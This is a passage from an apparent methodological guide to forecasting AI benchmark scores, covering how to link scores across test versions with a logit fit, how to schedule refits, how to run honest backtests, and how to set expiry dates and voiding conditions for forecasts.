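| Model | Version 1 | Capability (logit) | Version 2 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | −1.39 | 26% | −1.05 |
| B | 40% | −0.41 | 53% | 0.12 |
| C | 60% | 0.41 | 75% | 1.10 |

A straight line through the logits gives

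logit(version 2) = 0.61 + 1.20·logit(version 1)

Suppose the registered forecast was 70% on version 1, with an interval from 60% to 79%. On version 2 this becomes 84%, with an interval from 75% to 90%. A new model then scores 78% on version 2, which converts to about 63% on version 1. It fell 6 points short of the version 2 forecast but stayed inside the interval. Without the link, its 78% would have been compared with the original 70%, and it would have seemed to beat the forecast by 8 points.

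The link has its own errors, so the forecaster should check it on a fourth shared model left out of the fit. If that model scored 50% on version 1, it should score about 65% on version 2. The shared models should also cover the range of the forecast, which they don't in this example because the best of them scored only 60% on version 1. Errors in the old version's answer key are a more serious problem. If a third of its answers were wrong, even a perfect model could score only about 67%, and the formula would need a lower maximum.

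The shared models should also come from several companies. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than expected from their overall capability on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If all the shared models had the same strengths, the link could be wrong for other companies' models. A forecaster who builds an index from many benchmarks should link the two versions first and enter the result once, because entering both versions gives that benchmark double weight.

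### Refits and expiry dates

Forecasters should update their curves as new models appear, but on a schedule, such as every three months. They shouldn't refit whenever the trend seems to have changed, because apparent changes can be false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting accelerations still found one 38% of the time on average. Forecasters should date each refit as a new forecast, and keep the old forecast and score it separately. Otherwise, frequent updates would hide how far off the earlier forecasts were.

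A backtest should also use only the scores that were available on the date it simulates. Leaving newer models out of the fit isn't enough if the older models' scores were revised after that date, as happened when METR corrected its time horizon for GPT-5.

A forecast should also state when it expires. A forecast of the loss that a fixed recipe will reach with 10^26 FLOP doesn't need an expiry date, since somebody could train the model in ten years and check. But an estimate of how much compute the best current methods need to reach a given score goes out of date quickly. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, the estimate is too high by a factor of 2 after about eight months. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, this takes less than five months, and at a factor of 60, about two months.

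A forecaster might declare a forecast void if the benchmark's owner withdraws the test, or if an audit finds faults in more than a tenth of the questions and nobody reruns the shared models. These conditions have to be in the original forecast, and they must not depend on whether the score so far supports the forecast. A void forecast counts as neither right nor wrong, but it should stay in the published total, because if half of someone's forecasts are void, the accuracy of the other half is hard to interpret.
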